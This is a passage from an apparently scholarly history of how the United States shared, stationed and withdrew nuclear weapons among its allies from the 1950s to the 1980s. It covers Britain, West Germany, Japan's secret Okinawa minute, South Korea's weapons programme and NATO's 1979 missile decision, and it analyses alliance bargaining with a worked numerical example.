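A host country has the most control over its own territory and personnel. It can refuse to take the weapons, as the Nordic countries do in peacetime, or send them back, as Canada did with its last nuclear air-defence warheads in 1984. Belgium's parliament narrowly rejected a resolution to remove the bombs from the country, and two of the three parties that formed Germany's government in 2021 had campaigned for removal before the coalition agreed to keep them. A host could also ground its own pilots. This would take its aircraft out of the plan, but the United States could move the bombs to another base and load them on American aircraft.

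A host government would find it harder to refuse a launch by American forces from its own territory. Britain tried longest to get a clear rule. In December 1950, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman promised the prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he would hear Britain's views before any use of the bomb, except after an attack on the United States itself. The National Security Archive recounts that Truman refused to put this in writing. In 1952 the two governments announced that the use of bases in Britain in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision", but "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". The second phrase allowed the United States to act alone if it thought there was no time to talk.

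Later agreements added procedures but did not close that gap. In 1958 officials set out how the president and the prime minister would confer by telephone. On short warning of an attack, bombers could take off and fly to a specified line, but they could not cross it without definite orders. Eisenhower still refused to give Britain a veto over his response to a sudden attack, even for weapons stationed in Britain. The British kept asking because, as the American official Richard Breithut wrote, they feared independent American action "either because we might not come to its defense in time" or because Washington might start a war and drag Britain into it. New presidents and prime ministers renewed the understandings when they took office.

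Some weapons gave the host more formal control. Launching the Thor missiles in Britain required both an American and a British key. The agreement on Jupiter missiles in Italy gave the Italian government a veto, but the National Security Archive notes that NATO's supreme commander could in practice use them in an emergency. Firing American air-defence weapons over Canada also required Canadian approval, until standing orders for emergencies made this requirement largely meaningless.

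A host country's right to refuse a nuclear launch ends at its borders. In 1960 Britain agreed to provide a berth in Scotland for American submarines armed with Polaris missiles. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a joint decision on any launch within 100 miles of Britain. Eisenhower promised only that the submarines would not fire from British territorial waters without British consent, and that elsewhere he would take "every possible step to consult". A submarine could therefore sail a short distance out from Scotland and legitimately launch its missiles over British objections. Britain had once held a much broader right under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which required Britain and the United States to get each other's consent before using the bomb, but that understanding lapsed soon after the war, before NATO existed. NATO's members have no such right over American weapons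 based outside their territory. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the American position in the early Cold War was that no president would allow allies a veto.

Other host countries got less than Britain. Washington kept its understandings with Britain secret, partly because Eisenhower's government saw "no point in whetting the appetite of other NATO countries". West Germany, which had far more American weapons on its soil, received a limited consultation arrangement in 1968. A Kennedy-era document in a National Security Archive (2020) collection covers which foreign governments the United States needed to consult, as well as American nuclear deployments in countries whose governments Washington thought it did not need to consult.

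### Does sharing break the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

While NATO was settling these arrangements, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Article I forbids nuclear-armed members to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anybody "directly, or indirectly". Article II forbids the other members to receive them.

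NATO holds that nuclear sharing predates the Non-Proliferation Treaty and fully complies with it. In peacetime the United States keeps custody of the weapons, and training a Belgian pilot does not give Belgium control of a bomb. The difficulty arises in a war, when American personnel would give that pilot a live weapon. The United States told its allies in 1967 that the treaty would no longer apply once there was a decision to go to war, and it made this interpretation public the following year.

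Supporters of this position also argue that the Soviet Union knew about NATO's arrangements. Kristensen and colleagues, drawing on the historian William Alberque, report that Moscow said in 1966 that it had no concern about planning and consultation within NATO, while Washington promised never to give up its veto over the launch of its own weapons. The two governments then jointly drafted Articles I and II to allow NATO's existing arrangements and keep West Germany from gaining control of nuclear weapons.

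For more than a decade, Russian officials have accused the United States of violating both articles. *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025), from the Russian institute PIR Center, argues that archival documents do not show Soviet agreement with the American interpretation, only a tacit understanding that questioning it in public would hinder the deal.

Both accounts can be largely true. The Soviet Union knew about the bombs when it signed, so it is hard to claim now that sharing was a hidden breach. But keeping quiet to save a negotiation is weaker than agreeing, and a private understanding between two governments cannot settle what the treaty means for its other members, who agreed to a text that makes no exception for war. Russia weakened its own complaint in 2023 by announcing a similar arrangement with Belarus, which President Vladimir Putin justified by pointing to the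 American one.

The allies' lack of control over American nuclear weapons had been a matter of American preference, and the bargain made it a promise to the Soviet Union as well. A declassified memorandum from the National Security Archive summarises American policy as no transfer of weapons and no relinquishing of American control. It also records a decision to show new treaty language to the Soviet Union before raising it with the Germans and other allies. The secretary of state saw no use in upsetting the allies until he was sure that Moscow was serious, and reasoned that no wording would bind anyone until the allies had been consulted.

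### West Germany gives up the bomb

The treaty was aimed at West Germany more than at any other American ally. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister and leader of the Bavarian conservatives, led the opposition to signing it. He feared that it would leave Germany "boxed in", according to Payne's *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* (2026). The journal American Affairs quotes him calling it a "new Versailles of cosmic dimensions", a reference to the 1919 treaty that punished Germany.

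Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* argues from West German history between 1954 and 1969 that protection alone was not enough to keep an ally from seeking a bomb, although the usual explanation for allies' restraint is that protection makes a national bomb unnecessary. An ally in danger can never be fully sure that its protector will stay committed, so it has reason to want both a guarantee and a bomb. The protector therefore has to threaten to abandon the ally if it builds the bomb and promise to keep protecting it if it does not. The threat works when the ally depends heavily on the protector for its defence.

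Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the historical case convincing. West German leaders were interested in nuclear arms even though their country had a formal treaty, hundreds of thousands of American troops and nuclear weapons on its soil. By Gerzhoy's count, 12 of 27 American client states explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Bonn began to consider them again when the Johnson administration dropped the Multilateral Force, and Gerzhoy concludes that German leaders backed away only under American pressure combined with assurances. American Affairs gives one example of this pressure, writing that "Bonn took the hint" after Washington warned that it would have to cut its role in Europe drastically unless Bonn helped with the American balance-of-payments deficit.

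Miller asks what reassures an ally, since losing a share in a fleet seems to have mattered as much as troops did. He also asks why the West German government did not expect the pressure. He suggests that the United States had no reputation for enforcing restraint until the 1970s, when it also pressed South Korea to end a weapons programme.

The episode closely resembles Pettit's example of the agency that threatens to withhold assistance. Washington could abandon West Germany and, on Gerzhoy's account, used that power to change its policy. This is a stronger charge than the one against the kind master, who never interferes. But West German voters also had a say. Willy Brandt, the foreign minister and leader of the Social Democrats, supported the treaty, and his government signed it after the election of September 1969 made him chancellor. Pressure may explain why the nuclear option became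 so unattractive, and the election why West Germany signed when it did. West Germany could still choose freely among the options that remained after its stronger ally had removed one.

### Do the stationed weapons deter, or reassure?

Hosting bombs may still be worthwhile if it makes an attack less likely. A protector can show that it is serious by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a defence treaty, or by spending money in advance, for example to keep weapons abroad. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser compared the two in *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014), using data on alliances, foreign nuclear deployments and military disputes from 1950 to 2000. They found that states with a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to be attacked, but that stationing nuclear weapons on an ally's territory added no detectable protection.

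If the United States put its weapons where the danger was greatest, then without those weapons the host countries would have faced more attacks than other allies, so an equal rate of attacks could hide a real benefit. The statistics can correct for this only as far as they measure the danger.

Sorg asked why the United States put nuclear weapons where it did. He compiled a dataset of the American nuclear delivery systems stationed abroad since 1954, in 14 host countries, and tested which characteristics of allies made a deployment more likely. The evidence largely supported his expectation that Washington used the weapons to assure allies who might otherwise act independently of it. It also supported the idea that the weapons helped the United States project power, but it did not support his hypotheses about extended deterrence. West Germany fits the pattern of assurance, since it hosted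 the weapons on a large scale and was the ally Washington most feared would build its own bomb.

Sorg and Julian Wucherpfennig then examined whether deployments reassure the public, using existing surveys and an experiment in which Germans considered a withdrawal of forces and Czechs considered a deployment. Foreign troops and nuclear weapons made people see less need for defence, but did not necessarily make them feel better protected. Sorg concludes that the United States stations nuclear weapons to assure its allies, but that this does not seem to reassure ordinary citizens. The surveys did not cover defence ministers with a seat in the Nuclear Planning Group, who may feel differently.

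## 1967–1991: Japan and South Korea accept protection without a share in decisions

From 1967, West Germany's defence minister had a permanent seat in the Nuclear Planning Group and could question American nuclear plans there. Japan and South Korea depended on the same arsenal, and the United States had kept nuclear weapons in South Korea since 1958, but neither country had a comparable forum until 2011.

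### Why Asia had no planning group

*Nuclear weapons, the United States and alliances in Europe and Asia* (Frühling and O'Neil, 2017) attributes the difference between the European and Asian alliances to the allies' bargaining power and to how much Washington needed their agreement. The level of danger does not explain it, since South Korea, like West Germany, faced a hostile army across a land border. In the 1960s McNamara wanted NATO to rely more on conventional forces, which required the European allies to change their defence plans. He could not force them by withdrawing American warheads, because they had built their forces around those warheads and withdrawal would have weakened NATO. So he had to persuade them, which he could do in the planning group.

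Washington needed no such agreement in Asia. Japan and South Korea each had a separate treaty with the United States and no duty to defend each other. They had established diplomatic relations only in 1965. Relations soured again in 1974, when a gunman who had entered South Korea on a Japanese passport killed President Park Chung-hee's wife while trying to kill Park.

Japan had more to bargain with than South Korea. It was a major industrial power, and it wanted the return of Okinawa, which held the most important American bases in East Asia. Frühling and O'Neil find that South Korea had minimal leverage and no influence on the shape of the umbrella over its territory. The United States did not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons there until 1975.

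The Japanese government also had a reason not to ask for a role in nuclear planning. A role would have meant sharing responsibility for the planning, in the only country that had suffered a nuclear attack. In a declassified letter of 1972, the acting secretary of state, U. Alexis Johnson, wrote that Washington had long preferred to avoid formal consultation under the security treaty, and that the Japanese government, "anxious to avoid responsibility for our actions, has agreed" (Wampler 2009).

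### Japan's three principles

China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964. According to *Nuclear Noh Drama*, an article on the secret agreements between Japan and the United States, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato asked President Lyndon Johnson in January 1965 to place Japan under the American umbrella, and Johnson agreed at once. In December 1967 Sato told Japan's parliament that the country would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or let anyone bring them in. These became the three non-nuclear principles. The following year the government added three other policies: reliance on the American umbrella, peaceful use of nuclear energy and support for disarmament.

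Japan could, without contradiction, ban nuclear weapons from its territory and rely on American ones elsewhere, as Norway and Denmark did in peacetime. But American warships in the Pacific routinely carried nuclear weapons, and they called at Japanese ports. The 1960 security treaty came with a promise that the United States would consult Japan before introducing nuclear weapons there. As the Americans understood a secret record of discussion from the same year, "introduction" meant only placing or installing weapons on Japanese soil, so a ship carrying them could enter a harbour without consultation.

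It is unclear whether Japanese leaders understood the record in the same way. In April 1963 the American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, met the foreign minister, Masayoshi Ohira, to make sure both governments were using the word correctly. Ohira had no Japanese copy of the record, so Reischauer took him through it in English, and Ohira accepted the American reading. Nine years later the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wrote that no Japanese government had challenged that reading since. He added that responsible Japanese knew it was not in their interest "to belabor the issue with the one ally that is underwriting their security". Laird was counting on Japan's dependence to keep it quiet, so the relationship failed Pettit's test of frank speech.

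### The Okinawa minute

The United States had governed Okinawa since the end of the Second World War and stored nuclear weapons there. Sato wanted the islands back, and public feeling about Hiroshima and Nagasaki meant that the weapons had to be removed (The Japan Times, 2019). Washington had set its fallback position in a presidential directive of May 1969, months before the two leaders met. Under the directive, published by the National Security Archive, Nixon would consider removing the weapons at the final stage of the talks if the United States kept emergency storage and transit rights.

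Nixon and Sato signed a secret minute on nuclear weapons on 19 November 1969, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database as *Agreed Minute to Joint Communique* (1969). Nixon promised to remove all nuclear weapons from Okinawa before its return to Japan. In a "great emergency", however, the United States would need to bring them back after prior consultation, and it "would anticipate a favorable response". It also wanted to keep existing storage sites, including those at Kadena, Naha and Henoko, ready for use. Sato replied that Japan "will meet these requirements without delay when such prior consultation takes place."

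An ally that has no share in decisions may still change its protector's mind if it is consulted. Sato gave up that chance by agreeing, before he knew what the emergency would be, to let nuclear weapons return to Okinawa. He did get the weapons removed in peacetime. Komine (2013) writes in *Okinawa Confidential, 1969* that Japan sought their removal partly because it feared entrapment in regional conflicts, but the minute allowed them to return in that kind of conflict. The promise may have mattered little militarily. The Japan Times, citing Japanese diplomatic records, reports that a former senior American official saw no strategic value in putting nuclear weapons back on Okinawa.

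The minute called for strict secrecy and two copies, one for each leader's office. Ryall's *Ex-US president Nixon and Japan agreed to deny existence of secret deal* describes American records showing that the two men agreed to deny that the deal existed. Kei Wakaizumi, a professor who had been Sato's secret envoy, revealed the deal in his 1994 memoirs. The Liberal Democratic Party, which governed Japan for most of this period, continued to deny that any secret nuclear agreements existed.

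After the party lost the 2009 election, the new foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, appointed an expert committee to investigate. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Document on secret Japan-U.S. nuclear pact kept by ex-PM Sato's family* reports that Sato's family had kept a signed copy of the minute. The committee reported in March 2010, and the government ended its denials. The experts regretted that many key documents were missing, according to Kyodo News' *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov't policy shift* (2010).

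Accounts differ on whether the expert committee counted the Okinawa minute as one of the secret pacts. The Japan Times' *Secret agreements to get along* (2010) leaves it off the list, although the committee printed the text in its report. A Space Daily report says that the committee confirmed the arrangement. The disagreement may come from how Sato handled the paper. If he took it home and never passed it to his successors, it probably did not bind them.

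### What Japanese voters accepted

Japanese voters knew about the umbrella and kept re-electing the party that relied on it, but they did not know its terms because their government told them that nuclear weapons never entered Japan. Ryohei Murata, a former vice foreign minister, said that each vice minister had passed the secret on to his successor. In an interview quoted in *Revealing "Secret U.S.-Japan Nuclear Understandings"*, he admitted that "the Japanese government has been lying to its people".

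The secrecy weakens the case for calling the arrangement delegation, since voters cannot set terms they do not know. The voters' own government did most of the deceiving and stood to gain from it. Wampler thinks the Liberal Democrats might have faced a political disaster if they had told the truth.

The public may have been less deceived than the denials suggest. Johnson's letter says that the Japanese government, the opposition parties and the press all believed or suspected that American attack carriers had nuclear weapons on board. Many voters may have preferred not to ask. But voters cannot easily hold a government to account for something they only suspect and the government denies. The alliance's survival after the disclosures of 2010 does not show that the public would have accepted the weapons all along, because voters no longer faced that choice after the United States decided in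 1991 to take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships.

### Japan keeps the means to build a bomb

Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976. In the meantime it developed the two technologies that can produce the explosive material for a bomb: enrichment, which raises the share of the useful isotope in uranium, and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both also have civilian uses, and Japan imported most of its energy. But a 1969 Foreign Ministry policy paper had recommended that Japan stay without nuclear weapons for the time being while keeping the economic and technical potential to make them.

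Scholars call this nuclear latency, a state's ability to build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly if it chose to. Frühling and O'Neil note that many regard Japan as the model case. Ladha's *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017) goes further and lists Japan with South Korea and Taiwan among the allies that went some way towards nuclear weapons despite an American guarantee.

Washington could have used Japan's dependence on American nuclear fuel and technology to stop the work, but it largely chose not to. Broader economic pressure would have hurt the American economy as well. Latency gave Japan some leverage, since an American president had to consider that a frightened Japan might build a bomb, but it did not give Japan a quick way out of the alliance. Turning civilian plutonium into a usable force would have taken years, with China and the Soviet Union watching, and Japan would have needed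 protection most during that time.

### South Korea loses troops and starts a weapons programme

In the late 1960s South Korea had about 50,000 soldiers fighting beside the Americans in Vietnam. Its leaders expected this to keep American troops in Korea. When Park met Nixon in San Francisco in August 1969, Nixon assured him that "we will not reduce commitments". Within months Nixon told Kissinger, his national security adviser, that it was time to halve the American presence in Korea.

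In 1970 Washington announced that it would withdraw a division, about 20,000 of the 61,000 American troops in South Korea, by mid-1971. President Park Chung-hee called the news a "profound shock" and asked for a five-year delay, which he did not get. Vice President Spiro Agnew made things worse that August by telling reporters that all the troops would leave within five years.

In the same month Park's government set up an agency for weapons development and a committee to oversee it. Work towards a nuclear weapon began in earnest in 1972. North Korean attacks cannot fully explain the programme, because the worst of them, including a commando raid on Park's residence in January 1968, had come earlier without leading to one. American nuclear weapons were still in Korea, but fewer American soldiers would now serve as a tripwire.

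South Korea planned to make its bombs from plutonium. It signed a contract with a French company for a reprocessing plant and sought a type of research reactor from Canada that was well suited to making weapons material. According to the National Security Archive (2017), a secret report to Kissinger, by then secretary of state, said that Park had told his scientists to build bombs by 1977.

American officials pieced together South Korea's nuclear weapons plans in late 1974 and early 1975. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, by two members of the National Security Council staff, warned Kissinger that people would take a South Korean reprocessing plant as proof of a weapons programme. North Korea would then press its own allies for the same capability, and China and the Soviet Union might see a threat to their territory.

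### What Washington threatened to withhold

Under the first approach that Lodal and Elliott proposed, the American embassy would tell Seoul that it could lose American nuclear assistance over reprocessing, in particular a pending loan from the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, for Kori II, South Korea's second American-built power reactor. The embassy would ask Seoul not to proceed with the plant and, in return, would support a South Korean share in a future regional reprocessing plant.

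Seoul resisted, and the threats grew. The evidence for them varies in quality.

| What Washington put at risk | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The loan for Kori II | The memorandum to Kissinger |
| American technology, finance and the "vital partnership" in political and security matters | The ambassador's own report of what he asked a South Korean official |
| All economic assistance, and the nuclear weapons stationed in Korea | A British ambassador's note of what his American colleague told him |
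| The whole security relationship | Interviews that participants gave many years later |

No published document shows an American official plainly threatening to end the alliance over the French plant. Such a threat would also have been hard to believe, because the United States wanted stability in East Asia for its own reasons. The threat to the reactors was easier to carry out. Imports had grown from less than 10% to more than 50% of South Korea's energy by the early 1970s, and the United States supplied most of the uranium fuel sold outside the communist countries.

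Washington also pressed the suppliers to cooperate, and South Korea dropped the plant in early 1976. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* credits the outcome to strong American pressure on Seoul and help from the French and Canadian governments, although France had been reluctant to give up the sale.

Park's government gave way without admitting that it had wanted a bomb. It had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975 while it still had the French contract, which was possible because the treaty permits reprocessing under inspection. Park's restraint was conditional. In a Washington Post interview that June, described in *Falling-out of nuclear suppliers*, he said South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if the United States removed its umbrella.

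In return, President Gerald Ford's administration put off further troop cuts, repeated its commitment to defend South Korea and supplied more advanced weapons. Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that an ally's steps towards a bomb can strengthen its protector's commitment, and South Korea seems to have benefited in this way.

### Carter's plan to leave

Jimmy Carter promised during the 1976 campaign to withdraw American forces from Korea. He disliked supporting Park's dictatorship and wanted to turn American attention back to Europe after Vietnam. In May 1977 he ordered the withdrawal of ground forces by 1982, starting with at least 6,000 soldiers by the end of 1978. The nuclear weapons were also to be withdrawn. According to an official involved, the White House did not want an analysis of the likely consequences.

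Carter also wanted Park told that any move to produce nuclear weapons would end the security relationship. The warning had lost much of its force because Carter was already planning to withdraw much of the protection he was threatening to end. In November 1976, the month of Carter's election, Park had told his economic adviser to develop the nuclear industry fully but "without making much noise". South Korea's foreign minister told a legislative committee that his country, as a sovereign state, could make its own judgment if national security required it.

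At about this time, South Korean contacts asked the ambassador, Richard Sneider, whether the umbrella covered their country, which had been an ally for more than twenty years. He replied that it covered every ally and that the question surprised him. They explained that Koreans had always regarded the American weapons on their soil as their nuclear protection, and that Washington had never explicitly promised them an umbrella, as it had Japan.

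Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979. Frühling and O'Neil cite pressure from Congress, a higher American estimate of North Korea's military strength and criticism from Asian allies. South Korea had no veto over the decision. The head of Park's intelligence agency assassinated him that October. Some nuclear research continued in secret, and South Korean scientists carried out undeclared experiments with plutonium in the early 1980s.

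### The weapons leave in 1991

President George H. W. Bush announced in September 1991 that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons worldwide and remove others from its ships. His main concern was the Soviet Union, where control of thousands of similar weapons was becoming uncertain. The decision also led to the removal of US nuclear weapons from South Korea, whose president declared that December that none remained in the country. *Alliances, Nuclear Weapons and Escalation* (Frühling and O'Neil 2021), however, dates the removal to 1992.

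South Korea now relied on weapons based elsewhere, as Japan had since 1972. It also gave up part of its latency. In a joint declaration that took effect in February 1992, North and South Korea promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants. North Korea broke the promise and later built a bomb. South Korea kept it, so it has fewer of the means to build a bomb than Japan, which Washington had treated more gently in the 1970s.

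### Do guarantees restrain allies?

South Korea's programme began and ended while the American guarantee was in force, so this case alone can support opposite conclusions about what guarantees do. Statistical comparisons of many countries should help. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines such a comparison with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. It finds that guarantees significantly reduce recipients' tendency to seek nuclear weapons. "Significantly" here means that the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, not that the effect is large.

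Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* distinguishes several kinds of security commitment, including alliances and nuclear weapons based on an ally's territory. In a dangerous region, a commitment can reduce a state's fear of abandonment and therefore its motive to build a bomb. But a threatened state may refuse some kinds of commitment, especially foreign nuclear weapons, because it fears entrapment. Japan's policy on Okinawa fits this well, since Sato wanted nuclear protection without nuclear weapons based there.

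The selection problem in studies of stationed weapons arises here too, because a protector does not choose its allies at random. Suppose there are 40 states, 20 in serious danger and 20 safe. Safe states never seek a bomb. Half of the endangered states seek one if unprotected, and a quarter do if protected. The protector covers 16 endangered states and 4 safe ones. Then 4 of the 20 protected states seek a bomb, against 2 of the 20 unprotected states. Protection appears to double the rate of proliferation, although it has halved the rate among the states in danger.

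The opposite error is also possible. If the protector offers guarantees mainly to governments that have already decided against nuclear weapons, the guarantees will look effective even though they changed nobody's mind. A government's private intentions are much harder to measure than the danger it faces. By Phillips's argument, an ally may also receive a stronger guarantee because it has started a programme, so cause and effect run in both directions.

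A yes-or-no variable for "has a guarantee" also fails to capture what changed South Korea's behavior. Frühling and O'Neil draw on Lanoszka's finding that allies respond more to American troop deployments and broader foreign policy than to whether an umbrella exists. Such data would count South Korea as protected in both 1968 and 1972, although between those years the United States withdrew a third of its troops from the country and South Korea began work on a bomb.

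### Bargain or coercion

The history supports two readings. On the first, Japan and South Korea struck a bargain. They agreed not to build nuclear weapons and gained protection that would have been expensive or impossible to provide for themselves. Both got better terms by being difficult. Japan recovered Okinawa and kept its reprocessing programme, while South Korea obtained weapons, loans and several years without further troop cuts. In his public warning about the umbrella, Park seems to be stating the condition on which he would keep the bargain.

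On the second reading, the United States kept the arrangement in place through pressure. *Proliferating Security?*, a doctoral thesis on how Washington treated states that sought nuclear weapons, argues that it used the threat of military abandonment and denial of technology to make South Korea give up its nuclear ambitions. The surviving documents support the claim about technology better than the claim about abandonment.

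One way to tell ordinary bargaining from interference is to ask what the weaker party would have had if the stronger one had done nothing. Without the United States, South Korea would have had no American loan, so Washington's refusing one looks like ordinary bargaining. But South Korea had a contract with a willing French supplier, and Washington went to Paris to undo it. That removed an option the United States had not provided, which counts as interference on Pettit's definition. The stationed troops are a harder case, because South Korea had organised its defence around them for two decades. By the 1970s, a threat to remove them was far more serious than declining to send them would have been in 1953.

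It also matters whether the freedom at stake was the government's or the people's. Park ruled by decree after 1972, and South Koreans had no more say over his secret programme than over the American weapons. Pettit is concerned only for states that represent their people, so he would have little reason to object on behalf of Park's government. *The Domination of States* takes the contrary view, on which South Koreans were subject to both Park and the United States, neither of which had consulted them.

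## 1977–1987: fear of being dragged in, and what refusal cost

In October 1977, five months after Carter ordered American ground troops out of South Korea, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, argued in a London lecture that there was a gap in Europe's protection. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on their longest-range nuclear weapons in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). If the two arsenals cancelled each other out, Schmidt said, the Soviet advantage in shorter-range weapons and conventional forces would matter more. He wanted the alliance to remove that imbalance alongside the talks, preferably through disarmament.

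Schmidt did not oppose negotiation. MPR's *Carlson Lecture Series* (1984), a Minnesota radio archive's record of a later lecture, introduces him as a strong believer in arms control. But the United States and the Soviet Union were bargaining over a balance that other countries depended on. According to the Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II*, American assurances seemed to calm the allies in 1977, but their worries returned in 1978.

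The SS-20, a new Soviet missile on a mobile launcher, was the weapon that most concerned the European allies. It carried three warheads and could reach all of western Europe but not the American mainland. In a House of Lords debate in June 1979, one speaker complained that its deployment was "entirely unconstrained by SALT limitations". That year Henry Kissinger, by then out of office, told a NATO audience that Europeans should stop asking for "strategic assurances that we cannot possibly mean", as Frühling and O'Neil recount.

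### One decision with two tracks

NATO ministers responded on 12 December 1979 with the double-track decision. The United States would station 572 new missiles in Europe from 1983 and meanwhile offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. The 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, all intended for West Germany, could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes. The other 464 were cruise missiles, which fly lower and more slowly, like small pilotless aircraft.

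West Germany had asked for reassurance, but it did not want to be singled out. According to Frühling and O'Neil, it refused to let its own army operate the cruise missiles or to be the only country hosting them, which surprised Washington. It agreed to host them once Belgium, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands had also accepted some.

The allies had gained a say in negotiations that the superpowers had previously kept to themselves. *Beyond Parity*, a history of the period from 1977 to 1982, attributes the missile talks to this influence. It adds that Ronald Reagan's administration then limited the allies' role to those talks because it believed allies should not dictate American arms control policy.

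### Why the same missiles reassured and frightened

Supporters believed the missiles would tie the United States to Europe's defence, much as Schelling had argued about nuclear weapons near the front. The new missiles could also hit Soviet territory, so Moscow might respond to their use by striking the United States.

Opponents thought the missiles would make it easier to fight a nuclear war in Europe alone, and they could find support for this in official reasoning. The speaker in the Lords valued nuclear weapons based in Europe because they gave NATO a way to contain a conflict "without an immediate resort to strategic forces", meaning the long-range American arsenal. To someone living in Germany, that might mean a nuclear war fought there. In October 1981 Reagan said he could imagine both sides using tactical nuclear weapons against troops without either superpower launching its main forces.

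About 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn that month. Women set up a protest camp outside Greenham Common, the air base in England that was to receive the first cruise missiles, and in October 1983 more than half a million people marched in The Hague. Some protesters wanted their countries to leave NATO, and many feared that a quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union would destroy their countries. Their governments feared that the United States would stay out of a war that began in Europe.

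Politicians were divided too. Schmidt lost office in 1982, mainly over economic policy, and his own Social Democrats then turned against the missiles. Time's *"Citizen" Schmidt speaks of missiles, peace and Germans* reported that he was still committed to the decision. His successor, Helmut Kohl, was too. Kohl won the election of March 1983, and in November the West German parliament approved deployment. The Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks the next day.

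The two sides resumed negotiations in 1985, and Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, about two-thirds of them Soviet. The Dutch government had put off its final decision on hosting NATO missiles until 1985, and it never received its share.

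Defenders of the deployment say that it brought the Soviet Union to an agreement it would otherwise have refused. Others give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce military spending and made concessions that his predecessors had rejected. Both causes were present, so we can't tell from the outcome how much each contributed. The treaty also revived the fear that had started the dispute, since some European officials worried about losing the missiles that tied America to their defense. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

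### The alliance security dilemma

In 1984, as the missiles were arriving, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder published a theory of such quarrels in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*. He credited the terms "abandonment" and "entrapment" to Michael Mandelbaum's 1981 book, and added an explanation of how easing one fear tends to worsen the other.

States that cannot be sure of one another's intentions have reason to form alliances before a war, because there may be no time once it starts. Each must then decide how firmly to support its partner. Firm support makes the partner less likely to leave or break its promise. But it may also encourage the partner to take risks, and it reduces bargaining power, because a partner that is certain of support has less reason to make concessions. Weak or ambiguous support restrains the partner and preserves bargaining power, but may drive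 the partner away. Rubin (2026), in *High, Dry and Allied*, makes the stricter claim that when the risk of abandonment falls, the risk of entrapment necessarily rises, and vice versa.

Allies also have to choose how to treat their adversary. A firm stance may deter or provoke it, while conciliation may reduce tension or look like weakness. This choice is tied to how allies treat each other, since an ally that supports a confrontational partner to avoid abandonment also becomes part of the confrontation. Snyder describes the hardest version of the problem as restraining a partner without alienating it while deterring an opponent without provoking it.

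The more an ally depends on its partner, the more it has to fear from abandonment and the less it can demand. Before 1914, France strengthened its alliance with Russia by promising more, but it strengthened its ties with Britain by getting Britain to promise more. Snyder argues that this was because France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, while Britain needed France more than France needed Britain.

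Snyder thought the dilemma was weaker in NATO than in the alliances of pre-1914 Europe, because the western Europeans had no comparable protector to turn to and the United States could not let the Soviet Union dominate them. In his terms, the Europeans depended heavily and directly on American help, while American dependence on Europe was mostly indirect, an interest in keeping it out of Soviet hands. Neither side could easily leave, so they could quarrel for years without having to settle their differences.

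Snyder omits domestic politics for simplicity and treats each state as a single actor. His theory can therefore explain why a government has conflicting fears, but not why ministers and protesters feared different things. Rubin's claim that the risks of abandonment and entrapment always move in opposite directions is also doubtful here. If the new missiles made a Soviet attack less likely without making the United States more reckless, both risks fell, which is roughly what the governments claimed.

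### An ally's choice in numbers

Suppose an ally must decide whether to support its protector, for example by hosting missiles, or to keep its distance. If it gives support, there is a 3% chance that the protector's quarrels will drag it into a war. If it keeps its distance, the chance is 1%. There is also a 10% chance that an adversary will attack the ally itself. In that case the protector would help a supportive ally 90% of the time and a distant one 50% of the time. Both being dragged into a war and being abandoned in one cost the ally 100. Its expected loss is

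(chance of entrapment × 100) + (chance of attack × chance of no help × 100)

The loss comes to 3 + 1 = 4 with support and 1 + 5 = 6 with distance, so the ally should support its protector even though doing so triples the risk of entrapment. A citizen who puts that risk at 6% rather than 3% would calculate a loss of 7 from support and prefer distance. The citizen and the government can therefore disagree even when they want the same thing.

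Now compare an ally that faces only a 0.5% chance of attack.

| Ally | Choice | Loss from entrapment | Loss from abandonment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed (10% chance of attack) | Support | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Exposed (10% chance of attack) | Distance | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Remote (0.5% chance of attack) | Support | 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Remote (0.5% chance of attack) | Distance | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

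The remote ally does better by keeping its distance. With these figures the two choices are equal when the chance of attack is 5%.

The protector can also threaten to punish an ally for keeping its distance. If it says it would help such an ally only 20% of the time, the exposed ally's loss from keeping its distance rises from 6 to 9. That ally would now accept almost any demand that added less than 5 to its losses, the gap between 9 and 4, whereas before it would have refused anything above 2. The remote ally's loss rises only from 1.25 to 1.4, so the threat gives it no reason to change its mind.

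The figures in this calculation are invented. *Alliance Risk Tolerance and Regime Type*, a master's thesis, cites a historical count in which states honoured 74.5% of their alliance commitments, but few of those commitments involved a risk of nuclear retaliation. The calculation also assumes a fixed chance of attack, though an adversary might be more likely to attack an ally that stood alone, or one that hosted missiles.

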